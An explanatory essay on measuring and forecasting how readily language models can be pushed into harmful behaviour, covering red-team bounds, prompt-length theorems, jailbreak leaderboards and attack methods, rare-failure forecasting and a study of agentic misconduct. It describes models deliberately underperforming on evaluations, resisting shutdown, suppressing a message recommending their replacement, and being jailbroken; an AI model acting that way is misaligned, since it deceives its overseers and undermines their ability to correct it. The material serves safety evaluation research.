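Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could make a model do by prompting it, retraining it or connecting it to tools. The developer employs a red team to play the attackers, and the limit holds if the team is more capable than the attackers it represents. In one example, a team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the lone terrorists likely to try, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The same team would be less capable than the whole open-source community.

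Whatever the red team finds is only a lower bound on the model's true maximum. But if a stronger team with more resources fails, weaker attackers will probably fail too, so the test gives a likely upper limit on what those attackers can reach, even though the true maximum stays unknown. This limit goes out of date as attackers learn new methods, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the test periodically.

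Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a model might do if something in real use unlocks dangerous behaviour. A red team can't recreate every situation that might do this, so the developer substitutes a model that represents the worst the real one might do, for example by instructing it to sabotage the company's code as effectively as it can. The developer then measures how much damage gets past the safeguards. The size of the eliciting region doesn't affect the result, because the developer assumes that the model has already met the context that unlocks the behaviour.

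The substitute must do its worst, but a model might hold back. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model to do its best on five chosen at random, and tests it on the other five. If the model deliberately underperforms on just one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, where training may not have corrected the underperformance. The developer could then mistake a low score for a lack of ability. A model that underperformed on many tasks would be easier to correct, because the training set would almost certainly include some of them. However, a poor score on a single task may stand out if the developer knows roughly what score to expect.

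A similar effect probably applies to eliciting regions. Training tends to remove faults that show up in many contexts and miss those that show up in few. In a model that has had extensive safety training, a small region may therefore be what remains after training removed the easy faults, and its small size doesn't show that it is harmless.

### Could a long enough prompt bring out anything?

None of this justifies ranking models by their maximum with no limit on the search. If attackers may use any prompt whatever, the maximum could be nearly the same for every model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that points this way. They treat the text a model produces as a mixture of two sources:

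P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a source that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. The model acts as if it were continuing a document by one of two authors without knowing which. Text that the bad author is more likely than the good one to have written raises the odds of the bad author, so the model becomes more likely to continue as that author would.

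The theorem makes two further assumptions. The first is that the bad source's sentences have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The second is that the sources stay distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence from the bad source raises the log odds in that source's favour by at least β on average, however much text has come before.

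The odds of the bad source start at about α, and each sentence multiplies them by roughly e^β, so they become even after about log(1/α)/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any small number ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that the following number of sentences is enough:

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The logarithm is what makes the result so discouraging. The next table gives the number of sentences, rounded up, when ε is 0.1.

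| Initial weight of the bad source | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million (10⁻⁶) | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| One in a trillion (10⁻¹²) | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 59 | 12 | 3 |

If β is 5, making the bad source a million times rarer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², lengthens the prompt by only three sentences. Other defences also lengthen the prompt without preventing the result. Under some extra assumptions, a standing instruction to behave well lengthens it roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length. If the developer samples n answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the prompt grows by log(n)/β sentences, which is less than two when n is 1,000 and β is 5.

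Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They estimated log(1/α)/β at about 3, close to the number of sentences after which the model began to misbehave. But the test covered only disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are very different from helping with a weapon. The researchers also had to use a specially trained copy of the model in place of the true P₋, which nobody can extract.

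They also found that β was about five times as high in the safety-trained model as in the model before that training. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right text. If β rises fivefold, log(1/α) must rise fivefold to keep the main part of the formula the same, so a behaviour's weight of one in 1,000 would have to fall to one in 10¹⁵. Wolf and colleagues leave this effect of training as a conjecture.

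### What the theorem leaves open

The paper's abstract describes the result as applying to any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing, but the theorem requires more. Model B misbehaves with probability 0.02 in every context, so no prompt of any length can raise that probability. B also can't be written as the mixture the theorem requires. A source that behaved badly on average would produce long texts full of misbehaviour, and B's probability of producing such a text approaches zero as the text gets longer, so the source can't have a fixed positive weight in B. The theorem applies when bad behaviour belongs to something like a persona, which persists once the text has brought it out. Language models plausibly have many such personas, but a small probability of bad output doesn't prove that they do.

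Su, Kempe and Ullrich note in *Mission Impossible* (2024) that the theorem depends on splitting the model into good and bad components and treats the model as a generator of single sentences. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the next sentence, and that a long harmful answer would need a different scoring rule. Su and colleagues instead model longer pieces of text. They separate what a prompt is about from how it asks, and let the attacker change only how it asks. They also assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them. They too conclude, from these different premises, that nobody can entirely prevent successful attacks.

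Yet the same paper has evidence that attacks can be made less successful. Su and colleagues changed the safety training objective and tested the result with 11 kinds of harmful prompt. One version lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. Developers can still lower the rate, even though an impossibility theorem rules out reaching exactly zero.

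*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that a model with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many, because someone can always add harmless text to make a longer one. For any length n, infinitely many of these prompts are also too complex to be the sole output of any program of n bits or fewer. But real models read a limited number of tokens, and the argument doesn't establish how hard the first prompt is to find, so a model with infinitely many bad prompts could still be very hard to attack.

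Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the mechanism behind Wolf's theorem in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They measured how Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed as the context contained more evidence for a persona, such as a psychopathic one. The probability of answering in character followed an S-shaped curve, as one would expect if the model were updating the odds between two sources. A formula fitted to part of the data predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98, and the amount of context at which the persona took over with a correlation of 0.97.

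However, evidence accumulated more slowly than in the main version of the theorem. After N examples, the log odds had grown in proportion to N^(1 − a), with a between 0 and 1, rather than in proportion to N. If a were 0.5, doubling log(1/α) would quadruple the number of examples needed. (Wolf and colleagues also consider a version in which β declines as the prompt gets longer.) Bigelow and colleagues could also move the crossover point by adjusting the model's internal activations, which suggests that developers may be able to increase the number of examples needed to elicit a behaviour. Because Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that models adopt within 128 examples, their results don't show that every behaviour can be elicited with enough examples.

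Because the curve is S-shaped, a test result means little without the limit on prompt length. Suppose log(1/α) is 15 and β is 5. The bad source then has a weight of 0.7% after two sentences, 50% after three, and 99.3% after four. A tester who stopped at two sentences would report an almost perfectly behaved model, while one who allowed four would report that the same model nearly always misbehaves.

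### The worst case within a budget

We can still make a more limited worst-case claim by reporting the highest elicitation probability that a stated search reached in a stated set of contexts on a stated budget. Cryptographers have long judged systems similarly, by their work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to break them. Someone who can try every key can break almost any cipher, so that possibility doesn't distinguish a good cipher from a bad one.

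For an attacker who draws contexts at random, this limited worst case depends directly on the size of the region. Let s be the total weight of the contexts with p(x) above a threshold t, using the weighting by which the attacker draws. The chance that n independent draws include at least one such context is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Models A and C, which tie if the search is unlimited, then come apart:

| Contexts drawn | Chance of finding A's bad context | Chance of finding one of C's |
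|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The models look alike again once the budget is large enough, so a developer has to decide which budgets are realistic. A curve of results against budget is more useful than a result at one budget.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to four leading models in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI. They built a pool of over 100 million possible attacks from publicly known techniques and tried 1,000 of them at random, then 500 that experts had put together. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

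| Model | Universal attacks in 1,000 random tries | Universal attacks in 500 expert tries | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |

The costs of breaking the models differed by more than a hundredfold. Looking only at each model's worst case would have missed the difference between Grok and Gemini, since both fail somewhere. Random attacks succeeded 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, while expert attacks succeeded 1.7 times as often. The success rates of the two methods across areas and models had a rank correlation of 0.93, which suggests that the experts mostly exploited the same weak areas more effectively.

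Even when none of 1,000 random tries succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4%. If the draws covered the pool evenly, up to about 380,000 of its 100 million attacks could still work. Timm and colleagues therefore give a minimum cost for these two models and state that the true cost may be unlimited. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had reported failure rates near zero.

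The choice of search method can even reverse a ranking. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the open model Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. They allowed each attack up to ten queries and measured, in trillions of operations, the computation it needed to succeed on half the requests.

| Search method | Qwen3-4B: success rate | Qwen3-4B: computation | Safety-trained version: success rate | Safety-trained version: computation |
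|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | never reached half | 67% | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 98% | 31.3 | 75% | 44.8 |
| Fixed templates | 86% | 21.2 | 83% | 24.5 |

The extra training made the model harder to attack by the second and third methods but easier to attack by the first. An attacker who can choose will use the method that takes the least effort, so the templates give the more relevant comparison here. By that measure, the training raised the effort needed by only about 16%. Within a single model, the effort also varied by a factor of up to about five between kinds of harm, which an overall figure would hide.

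Computation is an imperfect measure of effort. In the same study, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as one with 0.5 billion. But each query to a model 14 times as large takes far more computation, so much of that increase would have occurred even if the two models were equally easy to break.

A budget should also separate the effort of finding a context from the effort of using it, as *AdversariaLLM* (2025) does for its counts of queries, time and computation. An attacker who draws contexts at random needs a million tries on average to find one that makes Model A fail, but can then reuse it, while Model B takes 50 tries for every failure. B therefore takes far fewer tries for someone who wants one failure, but A takes fewer in total after about 20,000 failures. If the first attacker publishes A's context, everyone else can skip the search,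 so the stated budget must include what the searcher already knew at the start.

Some researchers combine success and effort in one number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives full credit for an immediate success, less for one that took more steps, and none for a failure. A low score could mean either that attacks rarely work or that they work slowly, which are different problems for a developer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes a measure that is easier to interpret, the predicted number of attempts needed to succeed on a chosen share of harmful requests, such as 90%. This prediction relies on extrapolation from smaller samples.

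A usable report of a worst case would state the search budget in queries and in money or computation, the hours and skill of any human testers, and the results at several points during the search. It would name the search methods and say whether they adapted to the model's responses and had access to its internals. It would also define the set of contexts searched: the languages, tools and kinds of harm, the longest prompt allowed, and whether the system's outer filters were on. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a search found no failures because the model is robust or because the search was short.

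The set of contexts needs particular care when the concern is the model's own aims. A model that waits until 2032 to misbehave needs no attacker to trigger it, so being difficult to attack offers no protection. To test for this danger, the set should contain realistic opportunities for misconduct and leave out attack prompts. A developer would still need a test that assumes the model has found its opportunity.

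## Can rare worst cases be forecast from ordinary samples?

Rare worst cases can be forecast from ordinary samples to some extent, provided that the worst contexts are extreme versions of the ones in the sample. A developer might test a thousand contexts before release, and users might then supply a billion more, so the worst context in use will almost certainly be one that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues draw an ordinary sample, measure p(x), the probability that a context elicits the behavior, for each context, and extrapolate from the highest values instead of searching for the worst context.

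Rare worst cases can be forecast from ordinary samples because the frequency of high elicitation probabilities and the highest one to expect both depend on the same distribution. Let p(x) be the probability that context x elicits the behavior, and let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that only one context in n reaches. Q(100), for example, is the lowest p(x) in the top 1% of contexts. If users supply n contexts at random, there is about a 63% chance that at least one reaches Q(n), but less than a 10% chance that any reaches Q(10n). The highest p(x) to expect therefore depends on how many contexts users supply. Q(n) also determines the size of the eliciting region, because the contexts that reach a threshold of Q(n) make up 1/n of all contexts.

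### Three risks from one curve

Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast three quantities for a model that will meet contexts x₁, …, xₙ:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, max p(xᵢ). The forecast is simply Q(n).
- The behaviour frequency is the size of the eliciting region at a threshold τ under the operational profile. The forecast is 1/n′, where n′ is the number for which Q(n′) = τ.
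- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure in the n uses, which is 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)). The forecast comes from simulated uses, with probabilities taken from the sample for common contexts and from the extrapolation for rarer ones.

A sample of 1,000 contexts gives a direct estimate of Q(n) only up to about n = 1,000, so estimates for larger n require extrapolating the curve.

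### Extending a straight line

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises from −2.6 when p is one in a million to 0.4 when p is one half, so probabilities that differ by many powers of ten fit on one short scale.

They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. It shows that the highest values drawn from a wide range of distributions follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the share S of contexts that score above ψ falls exponentially as ψ rises, so the logarithm of S follows a straight line:

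log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues use ordinary least squares to fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting S to 1/n gives a forecast score of −(log n + b)/a for the highest-scoring of n contexts. Since a is negative, this score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in n, and −log p shrinks by the same factor each time.

They expect the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy. A language model's prediction error falls as a power law as developers put more effort into training it, and drawing more contexts to find a higher p(x) is also a kind of effort. The analogy makes the pattern plausible, but the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

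In an invented example, the ten highest scores in a sample of 1,000 contexts run from about the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. Suppose p is one in a million at the lower end and one in ten thousand at the upper end. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Context | Score | −log p | p |
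|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Top 1 in a million (forecast) | −1.00 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

For 100,000 uses, the forecast worst-query risk is therefore about 1.7%, even though no context in the sample had a p above 0.01%. The same line gives forecast behaviour frequencies of about one context in 51,000 for a p above 1% and about one in 2.4 billion for a p above 50%. A developer who cared only about contexts where the model usually misbehaves could call this region negligible.

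If the line holds, the average p is about 1.3 in a million, so the chance of at least one failure is 12% in 100,000 uses and 73% in a million uses. More than nine tenths of the expected failures come from contexts rarer than 1 in 1,000, and the sample would contain only about one such context. Even the average can therefore depend mostly on contexts that an ordinary test barely samples.

The forecast in this example is sensitive to the top context in the sample. If that context had a p of one in a thousand instead of one in ten thousand, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would rise from 1.7% to 18%. If it had a p of one in a hundred thousand, the forecast would drop to 0.03%. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of any one of them, but they are still only 1% of the sample, and a different sample of the same size could give a noticeably different line.

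### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they had a model write 100,000 queries, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For aggregate risk, they went up to 500,000 by reusing queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

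The next table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. In one setting, which used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

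An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that such errors hardly mattered in absolute terms, where the average error was under 0.02. But they matter to a developer who needs to know whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

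Most of these tests also used a stand-in for the behaviour: the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which can be calculated from the model's output probabilities without sampling. But a model can convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a telltale keyword. The average worst-query error was a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 from assuming that the highest p in the sample was also the highest in use. When p stayed below 0.5 in the sample but rose above 0.5 in use, the forecast gave the right warning 75% of the time.

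In the experiment closest to a test of dispositions, nobody tried to make the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts that told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an assistant with a particular tone in a field such as sales or medicine. They asked it 107 two-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Where no system prompt in the sample had raised that probability above 0.5, the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 for their forecasts and 0.18 for the log-normal fit.

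The advantage disappeared when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score. The straight line was then off by 0.07 and the log-normal by 0.06. A combined score is closer to what psychologists mean by a trait, so a broad tendency may be easier to forecast from the bulk of the sample than a reaction to one question. However, choices between two written options are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

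### What the sample has to contain

All of these experiments drew the test contexts and the later contexts from the same distribution, and none of the simulated attackers adapted to the model. The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the sample size, whereas going from a thousand tests to a billion uses would require extending them a million times. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line during deployment, as rarer contexts arrive, and using it to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

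In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on newer models and real prompts and got worse results. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

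In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts of the worst result among 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. The example was chosen to illustrate a large error, but it extrapolated to only about eight times as many prompts. The failure tested, an offensive first word, is much milder than helping with a weapon, and the leading models of 2026 may behave differently. Still, the test shows that the method does not always err on the safe side.

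Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. One part is noise, which differs between models only in scale and tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten points. The method treats the top context in a sample of 1,000 as a 1-in-1,000 case, but on average it is somewhat rarer, so the fitted scores appear to rise too fast. Another part arises if the true relationship is curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low depending on the direction of the bend.

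The remaining error is the most serious for safety because it always makes the forecast too low. It occurs when the sample is missing a rare kind of context. In one of the paper's experiments, an especially risky kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of that kind, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the line describes the common prompts accurately but does not reflect the risk from the rare ones.

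Model C is an extreme case because it fails in only one family of contexts. If a sample misses that family, every p in the sample is zero. Model B is the easiest case to forecast because its p is 0.02 everywhere, so any context reveals its maximum. A model that behaves well until 2032 could have a perfectly straight line of low scores today, but the line would not help forecast its behavior that year.

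A successful forecast is some evidence about the model's dispositions as well as its risk. If severe failures appear as forecast from mild ones, both may come from the same tendency, whereas a sudden jump suggests a separate trigger. The evidence is weak, because extreme value theory predicts nearly straight lines for many distributions, whatever causes the failures.

Even a slight difference between the sample and actual use can make a forecast wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of contexts can be arbitrarily similar by two standard measures and still have values of Q(n) that are arbitrarily far apart once n is large enough. In their experiment where models had to keep a password secret, sampling only the mildest kind of prompt to forecast results for the other kinds raised the average squared error from 3.1 to 13.8.

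They change the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small sample and a large remainder, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment and greatly lowered the highest probability of a leak. A gentler version, which barely altered the model, cut the error about threefold on the WildChat prompts.

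A model can become more predictable while becoming less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard against making the model riskier and kept the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They warn that a model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. A check of several thousand longer replies found no sign of this.

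Straight-line extrapolation is also doubtful for a related quantity, success under repeated sampling. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) finds that the power-law exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, so success does not follow a fixed power law.

### Ignoring a chosen share of failures

A developer can also aim for good behaviour up to a chosen point between the average and the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for image classifiers, which small changes to an image can mislead. Ordinary training minimises the average error, and adversarial training minimises the error under the worst allowed change. The paper's method instead ignores the worst changes, up to a chosen share, ρ, of all allowed changes.

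They replace the maximum with the ρ-essential supremum, which is the smallest number u such that the error exceeds u on at most a fraction ρ of the changes. This is practically the maximum when ρ is 0 and the median when ρ is 0.5.

The same definition works for elicitation probabilities if we replace changes to an image with weighted contexts. The ρ-essential supremum of p(x) is then Q(1/ρ), the quantity that Jones and colleagues forecast. In the worked example, a ρ of one in 100,000 gives 1.7%. For the three invented models, the result depends heavily on ρ:

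| Share of contexts ignored | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Ignoring one context in 10,000 separates Model A's single bad context from Model C's family, which the plain maximum can't do, but ignoring one in 100 makes C look perfect. The parameter ρ therefore has the same role as the "suitable proportion" in Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions, and it needs just as much justification.

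Robey and colleagues justify their method by pointing to two drawbacks of worst-case training: it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and for some problems it can need an arbitrarily large number of examples. They argue that a few rare changes cause most of these drawbacks. When they aimed for correct answers on 99% of the allowed changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, their method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points. *PRBench* (2025) offers a standardised benchmark for this approach.

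A share of 1% may be reasonable for small photographs, but in a billion uses of a language model it would leave ten million uses outside the guarantee. If one failure would be a catastrophe, ρ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of uses. Direct testing then requires very large samples. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one context in a million fails, a tester would have to draw about three million contexts at random and find no failures, so testers are strongly tempted to extrapolate instead. A small ρ also does not protect against an attacker who searches for the contexts it leaves out.

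### Measuring a probability of one in a million

Extrapolation reduces the number of contexts a tester has to sample, but the tester still has to know p(x) for each one. If p(x) is one in a million, measuring it directly takes millions of responses for a single context. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. They draw responses from a proposal model, an altered and less safe version of the model under test, then correct for the difference between the two models.

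Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model under test gives response y in context x, and q(y | x) the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if a judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from k responses drawn from the proposal model is:

p(x) ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

Suppose only one response is harmful, and the model under test gives it once in 10,000 tries while the proposal model gives it once in five. In 500 responses, the model under test would probably never give it, and the proposal model would give it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. A hundred of them add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate for the model under test.

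In experiments, importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of about 0.0001 from 500 responses. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of responses needed most where those faults were rarest. However, the estimate becomes unreliable if the proposal model differs too much from the original, because a heavily altered model may produce plenty of harmful responses that the original would hardly ever give.

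The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most of the leading models. The judge's errors also limit the method. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000 as harmful, estimates of p(x) can't fall much below 0.001, however many responses the tester draws.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst case without needing the fixed sentences used in most of Jones and colleagues' tests. They took the prompts from their paraphrase experiment, which had 25 rewordings of each request, and put 30% in a test set and 70% in a set that represented later use. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n later prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The forecasts matched the results well at several thresholds. But the split appears to have been random across individual prompts. If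 so, nearly every request in the later-use set also had a rewording in the test set, and the result shows that a tester can forecast the worst case among new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting it among new requests.

### The propensity bound

A proposal model can also help find the contexts. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the propensity bound in 2025 in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes the bound as a lower limit on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. Transluce uses the bound to train AI agents that write realistic prompts.

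Training such an agent is difficult when the behaviour is rare, because almost every prompt earns a reward of zero. If a change of wording raises p from one in a million to one in 100,000, a few sampled responses will not show any improvement. As Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains, Transluce gets a smoother reward by sampling from a separate proposal model. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes the calculation. The proposal model, which shows the behaviour more readily, writes a response y to prompt x, and the reward is:

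λS(x, y) + log P(y | x) − log q(y | x)

S is a judge's score for how well the response meets the criteria, and λ sets how much that score counts. The other two terms compare how likely the response is under the tested model and under the proposal model. The reward can therefore rise as the behaviour becomes more likely, long before the tested model shows it. In the example of the reworded prompt, a tenfold rise in the probability of the same response would add 2.3 to the reward.

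The average reward is a lower bound because the average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Suppose only two responses show the behaviour, and the tested model gives them with probabilities 0.0009 and 0.0001, so the true p is 0.001. Both responses fully meet the criteria, so the judge's score can be ignored. If the proposal model gives each response half the time, the ratios P/q are 0.0018 and 0.0002. Importance sampling averages the ratios and gets exactly 0.001. The propensity bound averages their logarithms, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0006. If the proposal model instead gave the two responses 90% and 10% of the time, both ratios would be 0.001 and the bound would equal the true p.

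A high bound is therefore good evidence that the model has a real chance of showing the behaviour in that context, if the judge is right, but a low bound is not evidence of safety because the proposal model may have been a poor match. With graded scores, the bound applies to an average of e^(λS) over the model's own responses. This average grows when more responses meet the criteria and when they meet them more fully, which is why Transluce describes it as covering both how often and how much.

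Transluce's agents searched open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found behaviours nobody had known about, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts. These failures are more informative about the models than failures on optimised gibberish, because a distressed person could plausibly write a similar prompt.

A prompt can look realistic and still be extremely rare. Schwettmann acknowledges that these techniques find situations that may elicit a behaviour without showing how likely those situations are in the real world. Transluce proposes measuring the behaviour on real users' data, where researchers have access to it, and building realistic simulations of users. Either would let researchers weight each context by how often it occurs, and so estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

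## Do the contexts that are found reveal the model's disposition or the searcher's effort?

A longer search of the same model usually finds more eliciting contexts, and more effective ones, so the size of a region and the severity of its worst case both partly measure the searcher's effort. When a model resists shutdown in a carefully built scenario, the resistance may therefore come from a tendency to self-preservation or only from how easily the model is led.

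A low rate is ambiguous too. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model that rarely interferes with shutdown may have a weak tendency to preserve itself, or may only have learned not to meddle with procedures that people have set up. The two kinds of model would behave differently when a threat didn't look like a shutdown.

### How a search can suggest a false motive

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misconduct in the first versions of their test environments, so they kept changing the environments until some appeared, which in some cases took about a dozen attempts. They accept this practice for showing that a safeguard can fail, but warn that it can undermine any explanation of the failure. They use the term "circular analysis" for the mistake of tuning a context until it produces a behaviour and then drawing conclusions about the behaviour's causes from that same context.

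Their example is a scenario that threatens a model with shutdown. The model behaves well at first, so the researchers alter details and retest until one version elicits misconduct. They then delete the threat from that version, and the misconduct becomes rarer, which could suggest that the model had been protecting itself. But they chose this version because it elicited misconduct with the threat in it, so almost any change would probably have made the misconduct rarer. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because something picked for being extreme tends to look more ordinary once the conditions change.

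Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threat makes no difference to the model. With or without it, one wording of the scenario in ten elicits misconduct 41% of the time and the other nine do so 1% of the time, so the average is 5%. The researchers search until they find a 41% wording that includes a threat. Deleting the threat creates a new wording, whose expected rate is 5% if it is no more likely than any other to be a bad one. The threat then seems to make misconduct about eight times as common. Drawing more samples won't correct this mistake, because both rates can be accurate for their wordings. For a fairer comparison, the researchers would tune a version without the threat just as hard.

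Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each change on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, and by aiming for changes that raised the average rate. But they put a conflict of goals in 75% of the combinations to see more misconduct. Their tuning may therefore have suited contexts with a conflict better than contexts without one, which would exaggerate the effect of a conflict. They recognise this bias but think it is minor.

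### Twelve features varied independently

The 11 environments gave models opportunities to do things people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant filters a chief executive's messages, one of which recommends that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and an AI judge classed 132,669 of them (21%) as misconduct. That overall rate means little because it depends on which models, environments and features the researchers sampled most.

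Six of the 12 features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing aims of its own:

- whether the system prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people at the company want
- whether the model faces replacement or some other threat
- whether a person will review its actions
- whether the misconduct would achieve anything
- whether its written reasoning is private.

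The other six included instructions to act independently, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the amount of irrelevant material and the date.

The analysis used logistic regression, which models the odds of misconduct as a product of separate effects:

odds = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b is a starting level for the model and environment, and each c depends on the setting of one feature. An odds ratio of 2 means that a feature doubles the odds, so a rate of 1% becomes about 2%, 33% becomes 50%, and 96% becomes 98%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%.

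The researchers compared the two groups of features by measuring how much each improved the regression's predictions, both alone and when added to the other. In the 17 models with enough data, strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the total improvement, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. Neither explanation of misconduct fits this result by itself. The strategic situation should matter little to models that are merely easy to lead, except where it contains an instruction, and an instruction to act independently should matter much less than it did if models are purely strategic.

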